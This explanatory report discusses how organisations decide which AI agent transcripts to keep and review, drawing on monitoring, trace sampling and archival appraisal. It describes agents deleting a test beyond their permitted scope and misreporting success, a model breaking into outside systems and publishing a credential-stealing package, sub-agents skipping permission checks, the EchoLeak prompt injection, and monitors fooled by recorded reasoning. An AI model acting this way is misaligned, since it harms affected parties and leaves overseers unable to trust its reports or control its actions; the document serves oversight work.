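# Deciding which AI agent transcripts to keep and which ones people should review

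## Agent transcripts and the two decisions about them

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work towards a goal by taking actions. It calls a tool, such as a web browser or a code interpreter, takes in the result, picks its next action, and repeats this until it stops. A run is one pass through a task, from the first instruction until the agent stops, and a transcript is the stored record of a run. Engineers also call transcripts logs, traces or trajectories.

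Companies that rely on agents produce transcripts much faster than their staff can read them. They have to decide which transcripts to store, how long to keep them, and which of the stored ones a person should review. Archivists have long had more records than they can store, and auditors have had more ledger entries than they can check. Both professions have methods that apply, at least in part, to agent transcripts.

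### What a transcript contains

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a transcript as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide the same material into inputs, an execution loop and outputs. The inputs are whatever the agent has before it acts, such as the task, the constraints and the list of tools. In the loop, the model writes text, often including reasoning, and calls a tool, whose result feeds into the next step. The outputs are the final answer and, in a test, the grade. Transcripts usually also include metadata such as timestamps, error codes and counts of tokens (the short words or pieces of words that language models read and write).

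Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to repair a login page that lets people in when they leave the password blank. An invented transcript of the run might hold the following, in order:

1. The engineer's request, with the instruction to change nothing outside the login folder, and the list of tools the agent may use.
2. A call to the file-reading tool, and the 200 lines of login code that came back.
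3. A passage of reasoning: the code never checks for an empty password, so it needs a check.
4. A call to the editing tool, with the three new lines.
5. A call that runs the company's 42 automated tests. The result is 41 passes and one failure.
6. More reasoning: the failing test sits in the billing folder and looks out of date.
7. A call that deletes the failing test, then a second test run with 41 passes and no failures.
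8. A closing message that the bug is fixed and all tests pass.

The closing message is true but incomplete. An engineer who reads only that message and tries the login page will see a success. A reviewer can recognize the problem in step 7 only by also reading step 1, where the engineer put the billing folder off limits. Without that instruction, deleting a stale test would be routine. Kirgis and colleagues make the general point that reviewers need the full instructions as well as the actions to classify this kind of shortcut.

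A transcript is also different from what happened in the world. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, but the booking exists only if the airline's database holds a reservation.

Real runs can be much longer. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a Claude model had to carry out a machine-learning study and write the paper. The main agent made about 554 tool calls and handed parts of the work to 79 sub-agents, and the run generated about 13 million tokens. Using the rough rules of thumb of three-quarters of an English word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need around 650 hours, or sixteen working weeks, to read all of it. Readers skim program output, so the real figure would be lower, but it would have to be roughly a hundred times lower to fit into a working day.

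That is one run, whereas Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts in 2026 for a particular kind of incident. Such totals are hard to compare because tools count transcripts differently. For example, Docent, an analysis tool from the research organisation Transluce, can store a run with several agents as several transcripts.

### Keeping and reading

Which transcripts to keep and which ones people should review are separate decisions, because mistakes in them have very different consequences.

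Deleting a transcript is permanent. If the company deletes the login transcript after a week and its billing system breaks two months later, the code history may still show that a test disappeared, but nobody will be able to find out what instructions the agent had or what reasoning came before the test was removed. The security blog rud.is describes a similar case at Anthropic in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and one of its sub-agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but concedes that it cannot confirm this because no transcript was ever recorded. An investigator would be in the same position if the transcript had been deleted.

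An organisation that stores a transcript without reading it can still review it later. The same Anthropic report disclosed that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for outside contractors for eleven months, across about 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* ranked this as the most serious disclosure in the report. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of their warnings, so no warnings reached a reviewer. But the conversations were still stored, so Anthropic later ran a model over them. It found no evidence of worrying misuse in the 62 flagged transcripts that did not come from deliberate safety testing. These were chats with contractors, and a model's search after the fact gives weaker assurance than a working filter, but it gives much more than Anthropic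 could offer about the deleted jobs.

Reviewing a transcript late delays any response to what it shows, and late review is possible only while the transcript is kept. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that an early version of one of its models had broken into outside systems during a security test that January. The transcript had gone unread for about seven months, during which the victims heard nothing from Anthropic. Anthropic could make the discovery only because it still had the transcript, which a thirty-day deletion rule would have erased by early March.

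Keeping transcripts still carries risk. An organisation can correct most over-keeping by deleting transcripts later, but deletion doesn't help if someone has already stolen or leaked them. Reading too many uses up reviewers' hours, which they can't get back, though they can spend the next week's hours differently. Rules for what to keep should therefore be broad and somewhat generous, because future investigators will have questions nobody has thought of yet. People deciding what to read can be more selective, since they can revise their choices every week.

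### What review is for

Organisations look at transcripts for several purposes, and a choice that serves one can ruin another.

One purpose is to measure how often agents misbehave. This requires typical transcripts, most of them dull, and judgements with as few errors as possible in either direction. Another purpose is to catch individual cases, which requires looking for unusual transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that deletes a database. This is rare but easy to confirm once found, so the searcher should worry mainly about misses and can tolerate false alarms. *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), similarly distinguishes flagging problems for immediate action from gathering data for wider conclusions. A reviewer looking for more cases like the login run would be sensible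 to open every run in which an agent deleted a file. Many of those runs might be bad, but the reviewer still would not know how common the behaviour was among all runs.

Reconstructing an incident requires complete, verbatim transcripts of a few runs. When Anthropic investigated how its model Claude Mythos 5 came to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, its researchers read a transcript of 1,881 actions. Because they had the full transcript and not just a summary, they were also able to restart the model from chosen points in it, with altered evidence, to see whether it would act differently.

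Transcripts can also serve as proof to outsiders, who have no particular reason to trust the organisation's own reading of them. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, complained that an incident from April 2026 had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that Anthropic had begun reviewing its test transcripts two days after its rival OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office had also asked for evidence other than transcripts. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents. The wider access matters most because a company can show that an incident happened with a single transcript, but to show that nothing else happened, it has to let outsiders examine what it searched and how the search might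 have failed.

The conflict is greatest when deciding which transcripts to store. A company that keeps a random 1% of its transcripts can measure common misbehaviour quite well, but there is a 99% chance that it has deleted any particular transcript an investigator later asks for.

### The vocabulary of detection

People cannot read every transcript, so most organisations that review them at scale start with a monitor, which is a program that reads transcripts and flags or scores them. The monitor is usually another language model. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) calls such programs scanners and includes simple keyword searches among them. In one research project, Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.8 to check about 1,600 transcripts of research agents for cheating.

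The sampling frame is the list of transcripts from which a sample or search is drawn, and it may leave some out. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Its method of finding those runs had missed a set that included the January break-in. A better monitor would not have helped, because the transcript of the break-in was not among those scanned.

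A hypothetical example illustrates the remaining terms. A company has 1,000 transcripts, ten of which contain the behaviour it is looking for, and its monitor flags forty of the 1,000.

| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 958 | 960 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all transcripts that contain the behaviour, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of problematic transcripts that the monitor finds, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are problematic, here 8 of 40, or 20%. Accuracy, the share of all transcripts that the monitor sorts correctly, is close to useless when problems are rare, because a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time.

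Precision depends heavily on prevalence. Suppose the behaviour becomes ten times rarer, occurring in one transcript in 1,000, while the monitor still finds 80% of the bad transcripts and still flags about 3.2% of the harmless ones. Among 10,000 transcripts, it will now flag 8 of the 10 bad ones and about 323 harmless ones. Precision drops from 20% to about 2.4%, so reviewers will open about forty flagged transcripts for each real case they find.

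Precision is also easier to measure than recall. A company can measure precision by reading the forty flagged transcripts, but the two misses that lower recall are among the 960 that nobody opened. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise reviewers to sample the unflagged transcripts too. Even then, problems this rare are hard to find, since a reviewer who opened a random tenth of the 960 would see neither miss about four times in five. Testing a monitor against problems that people have already found takes less work but can make the monitor look better than it is. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* objects that this reveals little if employees catch only the obvious cases.

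### Why not keep everything and read everything

People don't have enough reading time to carry out this plan themselves. Pilditch and colleagues observe that reviewers' time cannot grow in proportion to the volume of transcripts. According to rud.is, Anthropic's monitoring of its own internal agents passes only about fifty transcripts a week to human reviewers. Sending people far more may even make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five agent actions a day to a human with one that refers five hundred, and finds the second less safe because the reviewer tires. That result comes from modelling, without human subjects, and concerns approvals during a run, so it is only suggestive for people who read transcripts afterwards.

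Models can read far more transcripts than people can, but using them costs money. Kirgis and colleagues concede that having the best models read million-token transcripts several times can be prohibitively expensive, though they argue that reading a few closely is still better value than running more tests. Anthropic, which owns the models, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that for test runs it had generally carried out only automated reviews of a sample, after the fact. Spending more would not remove the need for human review, because monitors can miss incidents. When Anthropic tried its newer monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, those that relied on the model's recorded reasoning missed the incident because that reasoning led them to classify the attack as part of a simulation. People still have to check the monitors' verdicts, so the shortage of reviewers'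 time remains.

Privacy is a reason to limit both keeping transcripts and having people review them. Cerb's *Agent Transcripts*, the documentation for a workplace software product, describes a system that records the full text of each agent conversation with the worker's identity and IP address, and never deletes any of it. It advises administrators to treat access to the transcript screen as access to everything anyone has said to an agent. Transcripts also include whatever the agent opens. If the coding agent had looked at the customer table to test its repair, the transcript would now contain those customers' details, and every reviewer who opened it could see them. Keeping such material longer gives a thief more to steal, and privacy law also puts limits on storing it.

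## What has to be recorded for a later investigation

An investigator usually starts from the damage and works backwards. In the login example, the code history shows that the agent deleted a test, but the investigator still has to find out why. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, worked out which records that would take. They borrowed from aviation and other fields in which investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes, and they sorted the causes of agent failures into three groups:

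- System factors come from how developers built the agent. They include its training, its standing instructions (the system prompt) and its scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that assembles the model's input and passes its commands to tools.
- Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or a web page with hidden malicious instructions.
- Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent handled what it had. It may have overlooked something, misunderstood it, chosen badly or bungled the execution. The label implies nothing about a human-like mind.

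The login run could belong in any of these groups. The scaffolding may have dropped the engineer's instruction to stay inside the login folder before the agent reached the failing test. The instruction may have been unclear about tests. Or the model may have had a clear instruction in its input and acted against it. The final code looks the same in every case, but each cause needs a different fix, so the company needs records that let investigators determine which one occurred.

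Ezell and colleagues derived their list of records from the possible causes of incidents and did not test it on many real investigations. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent, so the list is best treated as a well-argued proposal.

### The contents of an adequate record

The table adapts their list and applies it to the login run.

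| Record | What it helps to establish | Question about the login run |
|---|---|---|
| Full input to each model call | What information the model had when it acted | Was the limit to the login folder still in the input at step 7? |
| Versions of model, prompt and scaffolding | Whether a recent change caused the behaviour | Had someone changed the standing instructions about failing tests? |
| Reasoning and other output | How the agent arrived at the action | Did the reasoning mention the limit? |
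| Tool calls, results and errors | What the agent did and what came back | Which file did it delete? |
| Permissions and credentials | What the agent could have done, and who allowed it | Why could it write to the billing folder at all? |
| Links to other agents | Where an instruction came from | Did another agent ask for the deletion? |
| Independent system and network logs | Whether the transcript matches outside events | Does the code history show the same deletion at the same time? |

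The full input is the easiest of these to record incorrectly. A language model retains nothing between calls, so the scaffolding resends the conversation each time. In a long run, it may shorten or drop older parts to make everything fit. A log of everything that happened can therefore contain text that the model did not receive when it acted. Ezell and colleagues mention a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it doesn't receive all the terminal's error messages. Someone who read only the terminal's log would wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored them. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and any second model that checks the first.

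They use EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show what outsiders miss without such records. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Outsiders can learn from the public advisories what could happen, but not whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a legitimate request or identified it as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning.

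Storing each block of text once, and keeping an ordered list of the blocks in each call's input, takes much less space than storing every input in full. If each of *n* calls adds one block of equal size and the scaffolding drops nothing, the full inputs add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2 blocks. For a run of 554 calls, that is 153,735 blocks, about 280 times the 554 blocks of new text.

The record should show which version of a system was running, because developers change their systems often. In May 2025, an edit to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which the users' messages could not have explained. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o overly flattering, OpenAI suspected several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep change logs for training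 and scaffolding. To replay an incident, an investigator also needs the settings that control randomness in the model's output and a working copy of the old model.

Recorded reasoning is often the best evidence of why an agent acted, but it does not always reflect the process that produced the action. Training can make it less reliable. For example, if the grading process has access to a model's reasoning, the model can learn to write reasoning that scores well. The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this access was accidentally given in 5.1% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Where the reasoning and the tool calls conflict about what happened, an investigator should rely on the tool calls.

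A transcript shows what an agent tried, which may be much less than it could have done. The Office of Rep. Casar asked Anthropic which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach. Answering that requires a record of the model's permissions. Ezell and colleagues also want to know whether the agent got its access from the user, from the developer, or by creating its own account. They would record the state of each tool before and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Casar's office also asked how close a model had come to obtaining funds, which may depend on the state of an account as much as on the agent's messages.

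### Sub-agents and the deleted cluster jobs

In the deleted-jobs incident from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, nearly everything in the table was missing because Anthropic did not log the employee's use of AI. According to rud.is, the employee's main agent started its sub-agents with a setting that skips permission checks because of old instructions that nobody had revisited. Monitoring did not cover the sub-agents, and staff learned of the problem only from the damage.

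A transcript could have supported or weakened Anthropic's belief that the sub-agent responsible meant to delete only its own jobs. For example, the deletion would look like a mistake if the command had selected every job under one user name and other people's jobs ran under the same name. It would look deliberate if the sub-agent had first retrieved a list of jobs with their owners and then deleted other people's to free up machines. The main agent's transcript might not have been enough to tell, because the decision could have appeared only in the sub-agent's transcript.

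Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks, but they would not help explain a different error. The Risk Report acknowledged that monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. On 31 August Anthropic wrote that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Its longer-term goal, which thezvi quotes from the report, is to "gather, centralize, and maintain logs for all critical AI development activities".

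Recording links between parent and child agents would still leave out some influences. In another incident from the same report, several Claude agents shared a notebook while they searched for training data that looked harmless but would make a model misbehave. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, recounts that one agent decided to polish old techniques instead of looking for new ones, and wrote this in the notebook. Later agents followed its example. The automated scores stayed normal, and researchers discovered the change three days later, when someone opened the notebook because progress was slow. To trace how a decision like this spreads, an investigator needs earlier versions of any shared file and a record of which run wrote or read each part.

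Existing logging standards help record how operations are linked. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing software, gives each operation an identifier and stores its parent's identifier beside it, so engineers can reconstruct the tree of agents and tool calls. Its conventions for generative AI also provide fields for details such as the model's name, but their 2025 versions leave out the text of prompts and outputs by default. A company that keeps the default settings may therefore record the whole tree without any of that text.

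### Logs from outside the transcript

Even a complete transcript can contain false statements about the agent's surroundings. In the security tests behind the incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026, the instructions falsely stated that Claude had no internet access. An investigator with only the transcript would have to guess from the tool results whether the systems Claude reached were real. A log of outgoing network connections, recorded by a machine the agent does not control, would show whether they were.

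The transcript may never record some of the harm. In one of these incidents, a model put a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 systems downloaded it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the model neither reached these systems nor had information about them. One was a malware scanner at a security company, which routinely installs new packages to check their safety. The code sent the company's credentials to a collection point that the model had set up, and the model then used the credentials to access more of the company's infrastructure. The transcript could show the upload and the later use of the credentials, but finding all the victims required other records.

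Anthropic now asks outside testers to monitor network activity as well as the model's reasoning and actions. Investigators can use the network logs later only if they can match them to a run, so the clocks behind the logs and the transcript have to agree, and both records should include the run's identifier.

### Choosing which runs to store

Engineers who run large online services have long had more records than they can practically keep. A customer's click may pass through dozens of programs, and the record of its path, called a trace, is much like an agent transcript. Engineers have three main ways of choosing which traces to store. The detection lag, the time between an agent's action and its discovery, can be weeks or months, which weakens any method that relies on noticing a problem early.

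**Head sampling** decides whether to keep a run when it starts, usually at random, so the system never has to record the runs it leaves out. A company that keeps 1% of runs has a 1% chance of having the login transcript, whether the billing system breaks after an hour or after two months. If each agent makes its own random choice, the chance of having a complete record is much lower. At a 10% rate, the chance of storing both a main agent and its one sub-agent is 1%, and with two sub-agents it is 0.1%. The main agent should therefore choose once and pass that choice to its sub-agents.

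**Tail sampling** means deciding whether to keep a run after it has finished, based on signs of trouble such as an error, an unusual length or a warning from a monitor. This is much better at catching visible failures, but the system has to record every run first. A rule that keeps failed runs would probably discard the login run, which ended with 41 passing tests, no failures and a cheerful message. Tail sampling also evaluates each run separately. According to rud.is, Anthropic caught several attacks from compromised accounts only by looking across many requests over time. If each request looks harmless, a tail rule may discard the whole series before anyone can connect them.

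**Retroactive sampling** records everything, holds it briefly, and moves a trace into long-term storage only when a trigger fires. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (2022) presents a system that does this, called Hindsight, and argues that catching rare failures requires covering every request, which head and tail sampling cannot do at scale. Hindsight ends up reporting no more data than these methods but still captures the rare cases that show a symptom.

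The symptom has to appear before the system overwrites the data. In an online service, a slow response or a crash usually shows up at once. But if the login company holds its transcripts for a week, the failure in the billing system will fire a trigger about seven weeks after the relevant ones have been overwritten. Holding transcripts for three months would help, but the company would then have to store all of them for that long.

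Some AI companies' storage rules already work roughly like this. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for a default holding period of 30 days, and a detected violation of its usage policies triggered storage for up to two years. Ezell and colleagues recommend the same pattern more generally, with longer periods for agents that can spend money or handle dangerous material, even when nobody has reported a problem.

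Keeping transcripts for thirty days would have covered the three days it took to notice the shared notebook, but not the seven months it took Anthropic to find the January break-in. Companies should base the period on how long their own past problems took to detect, and treat that as an underestimate, since the slowest problems may still be undiscovered. Keeping a small random sample for longer also helps, because it doesn't depend on anyone having thought of the right trigger.

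### Four tiers of storage

A company can also keep every run but store less of it. The four tiers below differ in what an investigator can still do.

| Tier | Still possible | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Replaying the run, checking exact wording, searching for problems nobody had thought of | Nothing from the transcript, but all the privacy risk remains |
| Redacted text | Following the steps and searching for most kinds of behaviour | Exact replay, and any question that depends on the removed details |
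| Summary | Learning the topic and apparent outcome, and finding runs of interest | Checking the summary, and finding anything it omits |
| Metadata only | Counting runs, linking sub-agents, seeing which tools ran and when | The instructions, the reasoning and the content of the results |

The eleven-month failure on Anthropic's contractor platforms is a good test of these tiers. About 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors had access, and most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The Next Web reports that a flag meant only for internal use turned off the biological-weapons filters (classifiers) and the logging of their warnings. Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report.

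After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers, which left 62. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the 378. They found a handful of conversations with potential for both harmless and harmful use, but no clearly concerning misuse. The check came too late to block anything, but it used the raw text to generate new warnings in place of the lost ones.

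Redacted text would probably have been enough for most of this check, since whether a passage helps someone build a weapon depends little on the names in it. But Anthropic's reassurance depends partly on most of the conversations having been short. If redaction had replaced every contractor's name with the same word, staff could not have told whether fifty short conversations came from fifty people or from one. Giving each person a consistent code would preserve that distinction, and Ezell and colleagues recommend such anonymized identifiers. Redaction also has to leave suspicious tool results intact, because in a case like EchoLeak, removing the body of the email would remove the record of what caused the incident.

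Summaries would have worked only if the person or model writing them had thought biology worth mentioning. They are especially unreliable when the agent writes them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes coding assistants that report success while leaving out errors and timeouts shown in their tool output. The closing message of the login run has the same fault. A company that stores only such messages deletes the tool output that contradicts them.

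Metadata could have confirmed that the conversations were short and shown who took part, but it would have shown nothing about biology. It is still worth keeping for every run because it records which runs existed. Casar's office asked which period, models and types of test Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs had covered. With good metadata, investigators could answer that without opening a transcript.

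Limits on access can slow an investigation even when full transcripts exist. Anthropic said its privacy practices made it particularly difficult to investigate three overlapping bugs that had made Claude's answers worse (cited in Willison, 2025). A company can reduce such delays by deciding in advance who may open full transcripts during an incident and who must approve it.

As a transcript ages, a company can reduce it from full text to redacted text and eventually to metadata, but it can't reverse these steps. How soon to take each step depends on the value of each class of record, which archivists have methods for judging, and on the storage periods set by law.

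### Protecting records from alteration and gaps

An agent, employee or intruder who can edit a transcript can remove evidence of what they did. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases by June 2026 in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overreached and deceived. None of the 44 cases involved an agent effectively erasing evidence from its transcript or other logs. This is somewhat reassuring, but a fully successful erasure would be unlikely to be noticed and listed.

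The basic protection is to have a separate program write the log to storage that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. The agent's account should have no control over the log. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* suggests that the launch script record the task's identifier, settings and target files in such a log before starting the agent. Some trace of the run then survives even if the agent crashes or misbehaves.

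A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and changing even one character of the text gives a different code. For each record *r*, the logger computes

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ),

where *H* is the hash function and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the code of the record before. Suppose someone rewrites step 7 of the login run to hide the deletion. The code for step 7 changes, so the code for step 8 changes too, and so on to the end of the log. The last code will no longer match a copy that the company has lodged with an outsider. Without an outside copy the chain proves little, because someone who controls the log can recompute every code after the change.

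An organization can keep such a chain and still delete old transcripts if the logger puts a code for each transcript in the chain and stores the transcript elsewhere. Deleting the transcript then leaves the chain intact, along with proof that a record once existed.

None of this would have helped with the contractor platforms, where nobody altered the classifiers' log but the warnings never entered it. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* concludes that a switch that turns off blocking should never also turn off recording, and proposes comparing independent counts of what enters and leaves a system. On the contractor platforms, this would have meant comparing the number of exchanges, about 12 million a month, with the number of classifier verdicts. The comparison works only if the classifier records a verdict on every exchange, even harmless ones. If it records only warnings, an empty log could mean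 either that nothing was wrong or that the classifier was off. For that situation, the commentary suggests regularly sending a test message that ought to raise a warning, and treating the system as broken if no warning appears.

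## How archivists decide what to keep, applied to agent transcripts

Archivists use the term appraisal for deciding which records to keep and for how long. They have argued about it for a century, because governments began to produce more paper than any archive could hold. Some thought archivists should not choose at all. Others accepted that they had to, but disagreed about whether to judge a record by its contents or by the work that produced it. A company with millions of agent transcripts has much the same options, and archivists' experience gives some idea of how well each works.

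### Jenkinson, Schellenberg and Cook

In *A Manual of Archive Administration* (1922), the British archivist Hilary Jenkinson argued that archivists should not choose which records to keep. He reasoned that records are impartial evidence because offices create them to do their work, not to influence later readers. An archivist who picks out the interesting ones adds personal opinion to that evidence and separates papers that make sense only together. Jenkinson wanted archivists to preserve everything they received. If some records had to be destroyed, the office that created them should decide which, based only on its own business needs.

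An agent transcript comes close to what Jenkinson valued, since software records it automatically during the run. His worry about selection also applies, because outsiders who receive only the transcripts a company chose to keep can't tell what the rest were like. But his rule lets the company decide what to destroy, and the company has more reason than anyone to destroy the embarrassing transcripts.

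By the 1950s the US National Archives was receiving far too much paper to keep it all. Schellenberg (1956), one of its senior archivists, wrote *The Appraisal of Modern Public Records* as a guide to choosing what to keep. It separates a record's primary value, which is its use to the office that made it, from its secondary value, which is its use to everybody else. A record has evidential secondary value if it shows how the office was organised and how it worked, and informational secondary value if it tells later readers about the people, places and events the office dealt with. In the chapter on *Informational Values*, Schellenberg wrote that archives keep most modern public records for their informational value.

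The transcript of the login run has primary value to an engineer who wants to undo the repair next week. The instruction to stay inside the login folder and the deletion of the billing test have evidential value, because they show how the company controlled its agents and how one of them behaved. If the agent had also opened the customer table, the names in it would have informational value. For oversight, the evidence matters most, and information about outsiders is often a liability. But the company can't remove all of that information, because someone may later need to find the people an agent harmed.

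Schellenberg admitted that such standards could never be exact, so two careful appraisers may disagree about the same file. In *Appraisal and the FBI Files Case*, Steinwall (1986) objects more to the order of priority, which put the government's needs ahead of those of scholars and the public. A company that used the same order would keep the transcripts its engineers use for debugging and delete the ones an injured customer would ask for.

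Terry Cook's *Macroappraisal in Theory and Practice* (2005) recounts how he and his colleagues at the National Archives of Canada lost faith in Schellenberg's approach. Their alternative, macro-appraisal, ranks the creators of records before anyone opens a file. The archivist considers the variety of an institution's functions, its place in the hierarchy, the size of its budget and its influence on society. Within the highest-ranked institutions, the archivist looks first at policy records, then at records of general operations, and finally at files on individual cases. Cook points out in *Many are called, but few are chosen* (1991) that policy papers, statistics and audits often already contain what is worth knowing, so archivists can discard most of the individual files. Unlike Jenkinson, whose archivist waits for records to arrive, Cook wanted archivists to take an active part in deciding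 which ones survive.

A company could do the same for agents without reading any transcripts. It would list its agents and rank them by what each is for, what it can change and whom it can affect. But the ranking can be no better than the company's knowledge of its own operations. In February 2026, Anthropic would presumably have ranked its contractor platforms near the bottom, since it overlooked them in its risk report that month.

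### Choosing among millions of similar files

Most agent transcripts resemble what archivists call case files. These are files such as tax returns, welfare claims and court cases, which follow one pattern and can run into the millions. Archivists often used to destroy a whole series of case files because the few exceptional ones did not seem worth the cost of storing the rest, according to a leaflet from MARAC, a regional association of American archivists.

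Cook would still destroy most such series, either because other records cover the same ground or because the files are trivial. At the other extreme, archives should keep every record of births, marriages and land ownership, since people's legal rights depend on them. Between these extremes, an archive can keep a random sample or files chosen for a particular feature. Cook insists on distinguishing the two methods because only a random sample can represent the whole series.

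The National Archives of Canada learned from its "F" sample that an arbitrary selection rule can produce an unrepresentative sample. For a time in the 1980s, it kept the files of people whose surnames began with F, about 3.5% of the population, on the theory that they represented Canadians in general. But Korean surnames never begin with F, new spelling conventions changed the Chinese surname Fong to Hong, and the analysis behind the method had left out income and class. A company would make the same mistake if it kept every run that started on a Monday and treated those runs as typical, because some agents do their weekly jobs on Mondays.

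Random samples have a different drawback, which is that they miss almost everything rare. In a 1981 study for UNESCO, *The use of sampling techniques in the retention of records*, Hull called sampling "the worst of all worlds", and Cook quotes him with some sympathy. One of Hull's cases suggests a way round the problem. British tribunals that heard appeals against military call-up left a mass of files, mostly about tradespeople who wanted a little time to put their affairs in order. The archivists first took a systematic sample of the whole series, then kept all of the few cases that involved conscientious objectors.

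Archivists also have several ways of finding exceptional files. Cook reports that the US National Archives looks for cases that set a precedent and changed policy, led to extensive litigation, drew wide press attention, struck outside experts as unique, or took up space in the agency's annual report. But somebody has to notice these things and mark the file. An archivist has little chance of finding the exceptional cases among a million unmarked files ten years later. Sometimes the institution has already sorted the files in the course of its work. Canada's Pension Appeal Board, for instance, dealt with about 4,000 disputed cases over twenty years, out of many millions of pension files, so archivists could keep the board's files and ignore the rest.

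A file's thickness is a cruder sign of its value, but a clerk can see it without opening the file. It is useful because disputed and unusual cases produce more correspondence. When the National Archives appraised the US Justice Department's litigation files, it rated 24% of files with more than one section as having high or medium archival value, compared with 0.4% of files in a random sample. Cook warns that a thick file can also be dull. For example, a loan repaid monthly for thirty years would leave 360 receipts.

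An early large test of these ideas used records from the Massachusetts Superior Court. Michael Hindus and colleagues used a sample of about 4,000 files to describe some 2.7 million cases from 1859 to 1959. A plan for Cook County, Illinois, would have kept cases from periods that interested historians. Hindus and colleagues, quoted in the Society of American Archivists' dictionary, instead recommended a random sample, which would represent all of the court's business over the century. They also found that thick files were more likely to be of historical interest, a finding that was soon tested on a much larger scale.

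### The FBI files

From 1945 the National Archives allowed the FBI to destroy files from its field offices. The FBI had assured the archivists that headquarters held duplicates or summaries of anything important. The archivists looked at a few files that the FBI had picked for them, and saw no others while J. Edgar Hoover was director. In 1978, after critical press reports, they compared 76 field files, again picked by FBI staff, with their headquarters counterparts and concluded that the policy was sound.

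A group of historians, journalists and campaigners sued in 1979. According to Steinwall, they argued that the reports sent to headquarters left out signs that agents had obtained information illegally. One of the critics, the historian Athan Theoharis, also defended the value of files on unprosecuted cases, citing an espionage case in which the Justice Department dropped the charges when the acting attorney general discovered that the FBI had gathered evidence illegally. In January 1980 Judge Harold Greene found it "wholly incredible" that archivists could appraise such records without seeing any of them. In July, Greene (1980) restated in an order in *American Friends Serv. Com. v. Webster* that the FBI must not destroy files before submitting a proper retention plan to the court.

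The National Archives and Records Service's *Appraisal of the Records of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (1981) set out the plan. The records comprised about 25 million files in 214 classifications, from kidnapping to espionage. A team of seventeen read nearly 18,000 of the files, from headquarters, seven field offices and two offices abroad. The team sampled each classification roughly in proportion to its size, but took more than a proportional share from small classifications to avoid judging them on one or two files. Within each classification, the team took files at a fixed interval from a random starting point.

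Because of the earlier history, the archivists also took precautions against interference. The FBI received each list of files only on the morning of the reading, and archivists went to the file rooms to watch staff pull them. If a file was missing, a fixed rule determined which neighbouring file replaced it. The FBI could still cover the names of informants and some legally protected material.

For each file, a reader filled in a form and rated the file's research potential. A high rating meant historians could use the file as a primary source on its own. A medium rating meant it would add substantially to other sources, and a low rating meant it was useful only alongside similar files. More than 73% of the files had no research potential, and 0.9% were rated high.

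The team used these ratings to test common beliefs about which files mattered. As expected, more security cases than criminal cases showed at least some potential (37.3% against 23.5%). The decade in which the FBI opened a case was a poor predictor of its rating, except for security cases from the 1940s. Thickness was the best single predictor. About half of the files with two or more sections rated medium or high, compared with 3.9% of single-section files.

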